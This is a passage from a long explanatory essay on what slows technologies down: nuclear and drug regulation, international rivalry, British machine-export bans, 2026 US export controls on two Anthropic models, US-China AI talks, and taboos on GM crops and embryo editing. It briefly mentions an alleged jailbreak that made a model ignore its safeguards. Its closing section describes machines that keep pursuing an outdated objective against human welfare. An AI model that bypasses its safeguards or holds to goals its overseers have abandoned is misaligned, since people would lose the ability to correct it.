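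The NRC has also lost some of its independence from the White House. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of its commissioners, who said the president had given no cause. Commissioners who fear dismissal may find it harder to reject an unsafe application. Trump also told the NRC, in his licensing order, not to re-examine risks that the Department of Energy has already addressed in its tests, so a weakness in the department's review could carry over into a commercial licence.

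Supporters can argue that the first tests do not need the same scrutiny as a commercial plant, because small reactors at nearly zero power contain far less dangerous material, and they are probably right. Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat, argues that the country "simply forgot how to build", and eight-month construction is good evidence that companies can relearn. But a safe low-power test is weak evidence that the same approval process would catch a fault in a power plant. The public also has to take more on trust when officials write the rules in private.

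### How much of the delay was a choice

If an American drug programme now takes ten years, halving the gaps between trials would save about ten months, cutting the final review to two months would save about nine, and using a central ethics board would save perhaps six. Together these changes would save about two years, or a fifth of the total, without anyone accepting weaker evidence. Better recruitment would save more, although some diseases are too rare for hospitals to find patients quickly. Larger savings would require regulators to accept surrogate endpoints, shorter trials or computer predictions.

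The Vogtle timetable suggests that faster reactor licensing would save about a sixth of the total time. Regulation as a whole accounts for a larger share because it also slows construction, for example when builders need approval for a design change. The Department of Energy's tests went much faster, but they involved small reactors on prepared or government-backed sites. Nobody has yet built a full-sized commercial plant under the new deadlines.

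A determined president or commissioner can speed up a regulator within months, as happened with the vouchers and test reactors, but the gains may be temporary if they depend on that person staying in office. The 1992 drug fees lasted because Congress put them into law and companies paid for the extra reviewers. Having enough staff also matters more as AI produces more applications, because delays can grow rapidly when a regulator is working close to capacity.

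Limiting companies' liability also helped, but it would be harder to do for every new invention. Warp Speed protected vaccine makers from liability, and since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has limited what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. A government can take on some of the risk for a few urgent projects, but if it did so for thousands of AI-designed products, companies would have less reason to make them safe.

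AI tools can draft applications, check calculations and find the pages a reviewer needs. They would help most if regulators repeatedly received similar designs, as the NRC did from NuScale. But AI may lead companies to submit more varied designs, because it can design a new reactor for every site about as easily as it can copy an old one. Regulators would then have to repeat much of their work for each design, unless companies agreed to reuse designs.

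## Whether one country can hold back while others build

Almost every permission described so far is granted by a single country, or by a town within one. The FDA, for example, can keep a drug off the American market for years, but it has no authority over a hospital in Shanghai. If one country refuses a technology and a rival accepts it, the rival may grow so much richer or better armed that the first country has to accept it too.

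### How rivalry selects for technology

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has developed this argument in detail. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, he responded to the view of some historians that a technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone to act. Dafoe said that military and economic competition then "forces us through".

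He calls the mechanism *military–economic adaptationism*, and it works much like natural selection. People can ignore a new technology as long as nobody uses it to gain at their expense. Once one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. Leaders can also anticipate losing a war and adopt the technology before that happens.

Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms and most foreign contact for more than two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade. Within 15 years the old regime had fallen, and its successors set out to learn all they could about Western industry. Villagers had kept many guns for hunting and for scaring animals off their crops, so Dafoe's claim that the Japanese had forgotten how to make them is doubtful.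 But Japan had certainly fallen far behind, and it could hold back only until a stronger country objected. Selection can be very slow, however. In Japan's case it took over 200 years, partly because islands are hard to invade.

*Technological Change and the International System*, a statistical study of the past two centuries, found that countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more states and leaders had more rivals to fear. This supports the claim that rivalry speeds up adoption, but it doesn't establish that a country which refuses a technology will suffer for it. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, although he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments.

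Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI in *From AGI to ASI*. Dafoe is a co-author, so the paper isn't independent support for him. The paper lists seven things that might slow the step from AI that matches people to AI that outthinks large organisations, including a deliberate slowdown. Genewein and colleagues warn that economic pressure and international races may override such a slowdown, and that developers may move to countries with weaker rules. But they also say that a large accident, or even a credible near miss, could make further scaling politically or legally impossible. They don't predict which of these pressures would prove stronger.

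### What the argument depends on

Competition makes it hard for a country to refuse a technology only if the technology gives its rivals a large advantage. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one refuses a technology that would have raised its growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. After 20 years it is about 9% poorer than its rival, a gap that a rich country could tolerate. If the technology instead lets the rival grow by 30% a year, the rival's economy is 11 times the size of the first country's after only ten years. Whether a country can hold back from AI therefore depends heavily on whether AI adds about half a percentage point to annual growth, as Tyler Cowen expects, or makes growth explosive, as others predict.

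Rivals must also be able to copy the technology. If only one country can build it, that country can wait without anyone overtaking it. How long it can wait depends on how far behind the others are and on whether they can steal or buy what they lack.

Finally, rivalry rules out restraint only if an agreement to hold back is hard to check. Two governments that both fear a technology might both prefer to stop, but each will hesitate if the other could carry on in secret. If each can see what the other is doing, they could agree to stop despite their rivalry.

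### Britain's bans on emigrants and machines

During the industrial revolution, Britain used its new textile machines as fast as it could and imposed bans to try to keep them from foreigners. The bans are a good test of whether rivals can copy a technology, but not of whether Britain could have done without the machines.

Parliament passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, according to *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973). An Irish law of 1785 set a £500 fine and a year in prison for anyone who recruited textile workers to go abroad. A notice in The Gazette, the government's journal, applied the export ban to machine parts, models and plans as well as whole machines. It also offered anyone who brought a successful case half of what the offender forfeited.

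People took the technology abroad anyway. James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny in England in 1770, and an immigrant named Joseph Hague had built one in Philadelphia by 1775. Samuel Slater decided to leave Derbyshire after he read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded another immigrant with £100. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton in Rhode Island on machines like Richard Arkwright's. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom on a visit to Britain in 1810–11.

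At first, a machine was much less useful without someone who understood it. Hague tried and failed to assemble a spinning mule, a more advanced machine that had reached Philadelphia from England in 1783. By the 1820s foreigners could do more with a drawing or a sample, although British experts disagreed about how much. The London engineer Henry Maudslay thought the French needed only drawings from encyclopaedias. Manufacturers in Manchester, who knew textile machinery better, thought the French would need a full-size machine to copy.

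*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) concludes from government records that Britain's bans on the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's summary of that study, says smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. A parliamentary committee heard that about 16,000 British artisans had registered in Paris in 1822 and 1823, according to *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* (Grace's Guide). Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824.

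Britain banned the export of machinery, with exceptions by licence, until 1843. For part of that time, a mechanic could legally go to France and build machines that his employer could not legally sell there. In an 1826 debate recorded in UK Parliament's *Exportation of Machinery*, a speaker complained that machine makers had £20,000 of orders they could not fill while skilled men emigrated to do the work abroad. Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion* argues that the policy backfired because Americans learned to make the machines themselves and eventually did it better than the British.

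The bans may still have slowed the technology's spread. The jenny reached America in about five years, but Slater's version of Arkwright's spinning frame started work 21 years after Arkwright patented the original in 1769. The law doesn't explain all of that gap, since Jeremy's study of Philadelphia also gives weight to market conditions and technical difficulties. But even a few years' delay would matter to a forecast of the next ten.

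The United States later limited how powerful exported computer chips could be, but chips improved so quickly that the limits became obsolete, according to Lewis in *H200*.

### Valuable technologies that nobody raced to build

Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists technologies that people delayed or avoided although they looked valuable. AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI that Grace co-founded, has since examined some of these cases in more detail. The list includes nuclear power, gene-edited babies and genetically modified crops, though taboos complicate the last two cases. Three other cases are more useful for testing Dafoe's argument.

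Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year for its first 15 years. Dozens of governments could afford that, and a cooler planet might be worth trillions, yet no government has openly tried it. Even small experiments have been blocked. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a test flight for Harvard researchers after Saami groups objected, and Harvard later abandoned the project.

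The benefits of a project like cooling the planet might be enormous, but they would give the country that paid for it little advantage over its rivals. If India cooled the planet, Pakistan would get cooler too. Rivalry therefore gives a government little reason to go first, and a government that refuses to take part loses nothing relative to the others.

Biological weapons come closest to a real test of whether one country can hold back while another builds. President Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning them, but the treaty had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its facilities and killed at least 66 people.

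The agreement failed in the way Dafoe's argument would predict, but the United States continued to hold back, and it did not lose the Cold War by going without germ weapons. It already had nuclear weapons, which deterred the same enemies more reliably. Germ weapons are also hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own people. They were probably worth much less to a nuclear power than the size of the Soviet programme suggests.

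Grace also says that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. The ban wasn't total, since researchers in Maryland tested a vaccine on volunteers around 2000. Other countries were free to develop a vaccine but didn't, and companies had not brought one to market by 2025. Most of the deaths are in poor countries. A vaccine would have been very valuable to people there, but drug companies could expect little profit from it, and it would not have given any government power over another.

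Grace's cases are good evidence against the claim that people always build what is valuable. They are weaker evidence against Dafoe's argument, because none of the three technologies would have let one country dominate others that refused it. Asking whether a technology would give one country power over others also gives a clearer prediction in advance than the Mechanize essay's test of whether it had a good substitute. Under the power test, competition should put little pressure on a country that is slow to approve a new cancer drug and a great deal on one that is slow to adopt autonomous weapons.

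### How export controls took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

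The department was using its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. Its rules also treat the release of such technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Anthropic needed a licence for exports and for "in-country transfers", which pass an item to a new user within a foreign country. Officials had previously aimed such controls at chips and other hardware. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major case of officials applying them directly to AI models.

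The government cited national security, and both models are very good at finding security flaws in software. The dispute involved an alleged jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said it had examined a demonstration and found only minor weaknesses that other widely available models share, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

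Negotiation ended the episode. On 26 June Anthropic said the government would let it release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson report that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

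The order stopped both models worldwide almost at once because customers reached them through a single company that could switch them off. British customs officers could never have done the same with spinning machines. If Anthropic had already published the models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, anyone with a copy and enough computers could have kept running the models.

The episode is much weaker evidence about whether one country can hold back while its rivals build. The controls lasted 18 days, too short for a competitor to gain much, and the government was not trying to slow AI in general. Lutnick said the work on approving Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The order does give American officials a tested way to hold back a model for longer, if they decide that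 the danger outweighs losing ground to rivals.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

A government that fears losing its lead might hold back if its main rival did the same. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

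US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but without a text neither side can hold the other to specific wording. For instance, it's unclear whether a soldier who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute counts as involved.

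Even a written version would be difficult to check. An inspector can count missiles, but a weapon that requires a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and engineers could remove the approval step with a software update. The incident channel requires less trust. It could help keep an accident from becoming a crisis, which would benefit both sides whatever the other is building.

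None of these commitments limits how powerful either country's AI systems may be or how fast either country may build factories and robots. They could lead to such limits, since governments often talk for years before they sign an agreement, but for now they give no reason to expect either country to slow down.

### China's head start in factories

The United States may build more slowly than China even if it has better AI. China accounts for a little under 30% of the world's manufacturing output and the United States for about 17%. The International Federation of Robotics reports that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in American factories. If an industrial explosion starts from the factories that already exist, China has a large head start.

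Suppose China begins with 1.7 times as much industry as the United States, which matches their manufacturing shares. With better AI, American industry doubles every 12 months, while China's doubles every 15. The United States needs almost four years to catch up. If robots are the right measure, China's lead is almost ninefold, and catching up takes more than 15 years. If American permits add three months to every doubling, both countries double every 15 months and the United States never catches up.

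The calculation assumes that weaker AI only slows China's factories. If robots need more skill than Chinese models can provide, the extra factories may not help much until the models improve. China would also need huge numbers of chips, and American and allied export controls restrict its access to the best ones and to the machines that make them.

Chinese officials also refuse projects. After protests in 2007 they moved a planned chemical plant away from Xiamen, and after the Fukushima accident in 2011 they stopped approving inland nuclear plants. But China's government can usually overrule a town, while an American president has much less power over local zoning. If China began to pull ahead, Congress would have its strongest reason yet to take some zoning power from towns.

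### When restraint survives rivalry

Governments have kept agreements with their enemies when they could check compliance. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from far away. They left underground tests legal, largely because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell a small test from an earthquake, and they kept testing underground for decades.

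Restraint is also easier to impose when a technology has few suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government had not licensed any sales of them to China by the end of 2025. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine but had not yet made working chips with it. A monopoly can apparently keep a technology from a determined rival for years, though perhaps not permanently.

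A country can hold back on most of what AI might design without a treaty or monopoly, because the gain from any one product is modest and latecomers can buy it. A country that approves a drug two years after its neighbours loses two years of treatment and then gets the same drug. A country two years late with everything would be only about 5% poorer than a rival growing at 2.5% a year. If the rival were growing at 30% a year, the same delay would leave the country 41% poorer and possibly a generation behind in weapons. Ordinary permits could therefore survive international competition for a long time if growth stays ordinary, but would come under severe pressure in an industrial explosion.

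Advanced AI itself is harder to restrain, because the potential gains are large and much of the work is invisible. Governments can see the largest data centres from space, so they could check a limit on computing power more easily than a limit on research. But a limit on computing power would weaken as algorithms improved, as Erdil and Besiroglu warned. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year, and that better algorithms alone would triple it. At those rates, if two countries froze the number and quality of their computers for three years, effective computing power would still grow 27-fold, compared with 1,000-fold without the freeze. Growth under the freeze might be slower than that, since researchers need computers to find better algorithms. To hold AI at a fixed level, the two countries would have to keep cutting the computing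 power they allowed, and agree on each cut.

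## Whether imagination, demand and taboo limit what gets built

A technology can stay unbuilt even when no permit office or rival government blocks it, because nobody has thought of it, too few people want it, or most people think it would be wrong. AI can clearly supply ideas, but it is less certain whether it can create demand, and moral objections may be even harder to overcome.

### Who poses the problem

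Jones lists choosing which hypothesis to test among the weak links that still depend on people. If that is right, a shortage of good questions could hold back progress. Recent projects suggest that machines can now do much of this work, though the amount of direction people gave them varied widely.

Two employees steered every round of work on OpenAI's voice-controlled device. Insilico Medicine chose a disease and let its AI pick the protein to target. Google's agents had far more guidance for their operating system, because whoever wrote the thousands of lines in their prompt had already made many of the decisions.

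Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, gave its system much less direction in 2025. It supplied the broad theme of a machine-learning workshop and let the system propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers. Staff then picked three papers to submit. Reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The paper reported that a training method had not worked, which is a respectable finding for a workshop but not an important discovery.

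In all four projects, people chose the general area and decided which results to pursue. Both choices can be quick. A company can settle on a disease in one meeting and keep thousands of AI agents busy with it for years. People have also posed far more problems than they have solved. Nobody needs fresh imagination to ask for a cheaper battery or a cure for dementia, and mathematicians keep long lists of open conjectures. AI agents would have to work through much of this backlog before a lack of questions slowed them down, and by then they could probably suggest more.

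It is harder to say exactly what a good design would look like than to ask for one. Someone who asks for a better battery may care most about its price, weight or fire risk, and may not know which until they see the options. The limit is then people's attention more than their imagination. If an AI system offers 1,000 designs and a person needs an hour to judge each, the judging takes about six months of full-time work. The system could rank the designs first, but it would need to know what the person values.

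### What people want to buy

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu debated how economic growth would change if AI could do most or all human work. They estimated the chance that growth would reach at least ten times its usual rate, or about 20% a year per person, for a decade or more. Clancy put the chance at 10% to 20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%.

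Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", including limited demand, raw materials, licences and jobs that a machine can learn only as fast as an apprentice. He accepts that some industries may face no bottlenecks and could advance explosively. But those industries' share of spending will shrink unless people want much more of what they make, as in Cowen's cost disease argument.

For example, suppose people spend 5% of their money on entertainment. If its price falls by 90% and they consume twice as much, entertainment drops to about 1% of their spending. Another tenfold improvement would then hardly affect measured growth. People also have limited time to watch films. Clancy adds that they sometimes want a human to provide a service, as at a concert, and may insist that humans keep the final say in politics and law.

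A more speculative argument, which Clancy doesn't make in the debate, is that people need time to discover what they want. An AI system told to make money can sell more of what people already buy, but eventually they will have enough. It can also invent new products, but people have to hear about them, try them and work out how to fit them into their lives. The number of people and the hours in their day stay roughly fixed, however many products the system invents.

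In response to the general argument about bottlenecks, Besiroglu says he thinks AI could raise output 10- to 100-fold even if it could only ever do three quarters of all tasks. His reasoning is much the same as in his paper with Erdil. He adds that high prices would attract investment to whatever was still slow. He says a scarce resource could block rapid growth only if the economy can't do without it, nothing can replace it, and nobody can increase its supply by, say, tenfold.

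Human attention meets some of these conditions. Nobody can add hours to the day, but people could let an AI assistant compare products and buy routine things for them. An assistant would help much less with deciding whether to move house or have surgery.

Clancy replies that automation has always freed workers for other tasks and made the remaining ones more profitable to automate, yet American growth has stayed near 2%. He explains this with a simple model in which machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, so about 1% more people can work on each of the others. But every task also becomes 1% harder, which cancels the gain and leaves growth unchanged. Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth would probably require machines to take over tasks much faster, or to take over all of them. He thinks AI makes this likely because a system with all of a person's abilities could take over many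 tasks at once, with less need to reorganise the work around it. At the end of the debate, he describes any probability of explosive growth between 25% and 75% as reasonable.

Slow consumers also matter less if firms do most of the buying. A robot factory that buys steel, chips and more robots doesn't need anyone to develop a taste for something new. Suppose households buy four fifths of an economy's output and firms invest the other fifth in machines. If household purchases grow by 2% a year and investment by 30%, after ten years the economy is 3.7 times its original size and growing at more than 20% a year, although households buy only 22% more than at the start.

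China is a milder real example. It has invested more than 40% of its output for about two decades and grew very fast for much of that time. Chinese planners had a good idea of what to build because they could see what people in richer countries bought, but developers still built more flats than people wanted. Firms in the most advanced economies would have less to copy. Most investors also expect somebody to buy the final product one day, although a government that wanted weapons, or owners who just wanted more factories, could keep investing without ordinary customers.

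Limited demand therefore seems more likely to restrict how much people gain from an industrial explosion than to prevent one.

### How quickly people have adopted new technologies

In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published a study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, which found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They also found that newer technologies spread faster. AI has continued this trend by some measures but not others, because researchers count very different things as adoption.

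| Technology | What researchers counted | How fast it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Share of power for machinery in American factories | Under 5% in 1899, about half by 1920, nearly 80% by 1929 |
| Hybrid maize | Farmers in two Iowa communities who planted any | Almost none in 1928, nearly all by 1941 |
| Personal computers | American adults who used one | About 20% after three years |
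| The internet | American adults who used it | About 20% after two years |
| Generative AI | American adults who used it | About 40% after two years |
| AI in business | American firms using it to produce goods or services | About 4% in late 2023, about 9% in mid-2025 |

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared the adoption of computers, the internet and generative AI. The comparison favours AI partly because most people already owned a device that could run a chatbot, while the first users of personal computers had to buy an expensive machine. They also counted someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe as a user.

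The US Census Bureau's figures for business are more relevant to growth, but they still count a firm that uses AI to write product descriptions. They don't measure how many firms have reorganised a factory or dismissed a layer of managers because of AI. They also predate the models of 2026, which can do much more of a firm's work without supervision.

Hybrid maize is the best evidence that people take time to decide even when they have little to reorganise. It gave Iowa farmers about 20% more grain from the same fields, yet the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross found that farmers took about nine years on average from first hearing of the seed to planting it. Most then tried a small plot and waited another three or four years before sowing all their land with hybrid seed. A shortage of money during the Depression explains some of the caution, but many farmers also wanted to see how their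 neighbours' fields did. An AI adviser could answer a farmer's questions at once, but he would still have to wait years to gain experience from several harvests.

### Modified crops in Europe

Farmers in the United States began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, and these varieties now cover more than 90% of the country's maize and soybean fields. In 1998 the EU approved MON810, a maize that makes its own insecticide against caterpillars that tunnel through its stalks. Spanish farmers have grown it ever since, but it is still the only modified crop that farmers may grow in the EU, according to Guerrero's *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (2025).

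Shoppers and governments rejected genetically modified food. Europeans had recently learned from mad cow disease that officials could be wrong about food safety, and supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own brands. Several governments blocked new approvals from 1998 to 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the EU in 2006, but the ruling did little to change what European farmers planted.

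In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons other than safety. World Grain reported that 19 countries opted out for all or part of their territory. None of them was growing modified crops at the time, so the bans didn't change what farmers planted. The Conversation said the compromise might also help countries that wanted modified crops, such as Spain, to grow ones the EU had not yet approved, but that hasn't happened.

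The Spanish exception has grown. ANSES, the French food safety agency, reports that farmers planted about 70,300 hectares of MON810 maize in 2024, up from 48,200 the year before. Nearly all of it was in Spain, where the caterpillars are a serious pest. The total was less than 1% of the EU's maize.

Europeans have never applied the taboo consistently. They feed their livestock large amounts of imported modified soya, and in December 2025 the European Commission approved two types of modified maize, a soybean and a rapeseed for import (Castaldi, *EU Commission Authorises and Renews Four GE Crops for Import*, 2025). Refusing to grow the crops costs a country much less when it can still buy them.

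The EU has relaxed part of its refusal in response to newer methods. Scientists can now change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species, but in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the strict law on older modified crops also applied to these plants. The European Commission points out that this law dates from 2001, before the newer methods existed, and that some of the changes these methods make are similar to those from conventional breeding. It proposed separate rules in July 2023, and the European Parliament approved a final version on 17 June 2026 (*Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026).

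The new regulation divides plants into two categories. Category 1 plants are equivalent to natural or conventionally bred ones and will be exempt from the law on modified organisms once officials verify the equivalence, according to the *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. Category 2 plants are closer to older modified crops and will face stricter rules. The EU has also banned the new techniques in organic production, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*.

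The rules came into force in July 2026 but won't apply until 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling, because the European Commission still has to work out how officials will carry them out. MON810 remains under the old law because it contains a gene from a bacterium. Europe still objects to moving genes between species but has decided that this objection doesn't cover much gene editing. Amodei would call this working around a limit, since scientists found a method that removed much of what people objected to.

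### Edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He said he wanted to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No one outside his project is publicly known to have produced a child this way since.

People object to editing embryos for reproduction because an error could harm both the child and the child's descendants, none of whom can consent. Some also fear that parents would move on from preventing disease to choosing intelligence or height. Laws in 70 countries prohibit the practice, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). No country's law explicitly permits it, according to *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (Wits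 University, 2026). South Africa's health research ethics council included a section on the practice in its 2024 guidelines, but withdrew the section the next year after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected.

Several governments responded to He's experiment with firmer laws. China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, as BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports. Japan already prohibited the practice but had no penalty for it. In July 2026, its parliament passed a law that sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison, starting in July 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Researchers may still edit embryos in the laboratory if they submit their plans to the government.

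The American ban depends on about 100 words that Congress has added to its spending bills every year for roughly a decade. They stop the FDA from considering any trial involving an edited embryo. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2026 that would renew the ban for another year. Owners of the technology can also refuse permission. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the most precise editing methods, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes in people, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

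The science isn't ready either. Ordinary CRISPR cuts through both strands of DNA, which can damage or destroy a chromosome. In 2026 two research teams found that base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA, reduced this damage. But some embryos still had a mix of edited and unedited cells, and both teams found changes in the wrong genes. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and checking every cell would destroy the embryo. The philosopher Laurie Zoloth, quoted by Hunt, points out that nobody can run a trial without a pregnancy and a child.

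A few companies are trying anyway. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Fortune (2025). Its executives have said privately that they had found an interested couple, according to reporting discussed on KQED. The founder, Lucas Harrington, calls this inaccurate and says the company won't bring a baby to term until laboratory research shows the method is safe.

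Origin Genomics, in New York, tests its gene-editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. It also uses AI to help design tools that it tests on other cells. Its head, Cathy Tie, hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift the ban, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026). Tie's previous company, Manhattan Genomics, and a rival, Bootstrap Bio, both closed soon after they began. The two companies blamed money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

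A company could also go to a country with weaker rules. Preventive has considered the United Arab Emirates, according to The Wall Street Journal. Max Berry, who co-founded the biotechnology company Nucleostream, told a conference in 2025 that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy think it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. Both estimates could be right, because a clinic can produce a baby long before anyone knows whether the method is safe.

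### Why the refusals have lasted

Both taboos have lasted largely because breaking them would bring only small gains. Most European countries have fewer of the pests that make MON810 worthwhile in Spain, and can import modified feed. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, for example, each embryo has a 75% chance of not having the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who are virtually certain to pass a disorder on to every embryo. Editing would help more families elsewhere, perhaps including thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa who would otherwise pass on sickle cell disease.

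Many people found IVF repugnant when the first "test-tube baby" was born in 1978. But it gave many infertile couples a way to have a child, the early babies were healthy, and the taboo faded. By 2023 IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births.

The vividness of a harm matters more for embryos than for crops. People can easily imagine a child with a disease that a laboratory caused, but nobody can point to a comparable victim of modified maize. A large review by the US National Academies found in 2016 that approved modified crops were as safe to eat as conventional ones. Fear may have been enough to start Europe's refusal of modified crops, but the refusal lasted for decades without clear evidence of harm.

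Countries don't always need to share a norm. Europe refused to grow genetically modified crops while farmers in North and South America planted them on a vast scale. Agreement across borders matters more for embryo editing, because couples can travel and one willing clinic is enough to break the norm. R. Alta Charo, a legal scholar and bioethicist, told NPR that she fears this kind of tourism most. Tsutomu Sawai, a professor at Hiroshima University, has called for international coordination for the same reason, according to UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing*.

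These cases are weaker evidence about technologies that offer many people a large benefit. Berry argues that embryo editing is really useful only for enhancement, since embryo screening already prevents most inherited disease. Hundreds or thousands of genes influence a trait such as intelligence, and scientists don't know which combination to edit. If AI helped them find out, far more parents would have a reason to want editing, and the taboo would face a kind of pressure it has not yet faced. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many parents would use it reluctantly, because they feared their children would otherwise fall behind.

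AI might also weaken a taboo by changing people's minds. Opinion on gene editing looks unsettled. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities everywhere approved of editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, yet majorities in 16 countries called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. In 2024 Thomas Costello and two colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI persuasion on political issues with about 77,000 people in Britain. More than a third of the effect remained after a month. The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

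Neither experiment tested a moral taboo, and opponents of a technology can use the same tools as its supporters. Persuasion could still matter where a legislature is closely divided or has to renew a ban every year, as Congress does in the United States.

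## Who allocates money, computing power and land when machines do the work

Public opposition and slow permitting can hold back a technology only while the people who object or issue the permits control something the project needs. A town can refuse a data centre because its council controls zoning, and an investor can refuse to fund one because she controls the money. If AI systems came to do nearly all the work, people might keep these powers, or they might keep only their official positions while machines made the decisions.

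### Why people would have to keep choosing the goals

Patrick Francois, an economist at the University of British Columbia, argues that human decisions would remain essential however good machines became. His *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* (2019) responds to the model in which Aghion, Jones and Jones found that full automation could make growth explosive. Francois accepts the extreme case, in which machines make everything, invent everything and improve themselves better than any person could. He also assumes that people have found a reliable way to stop machines that work against human welfare. He thinks people would still have plenty of work managing the machines.

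A machine that reads scans for signs of cancer needs little managing, because everyone agrees on what counts as success. Machines that run a whole economy need a much broader objective. People have to write that objective using what they know and value at the time, and they may later learn more or change their minds. By then the machines will have spent years redesigning themselves to pursue the old objective. Francois argues that the machines can't replace it themselves, because they would evaluate any replacement by the objective that people now doubt.

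In his example, a society tells its machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare, and gives animals no weight of their own. By 2050 people have learned more about animal brains, or have become richer and changed their values, and many want to protect other mammals as much as themselves. Somebody then has to check whether the machines have been harming animals in the meantime.

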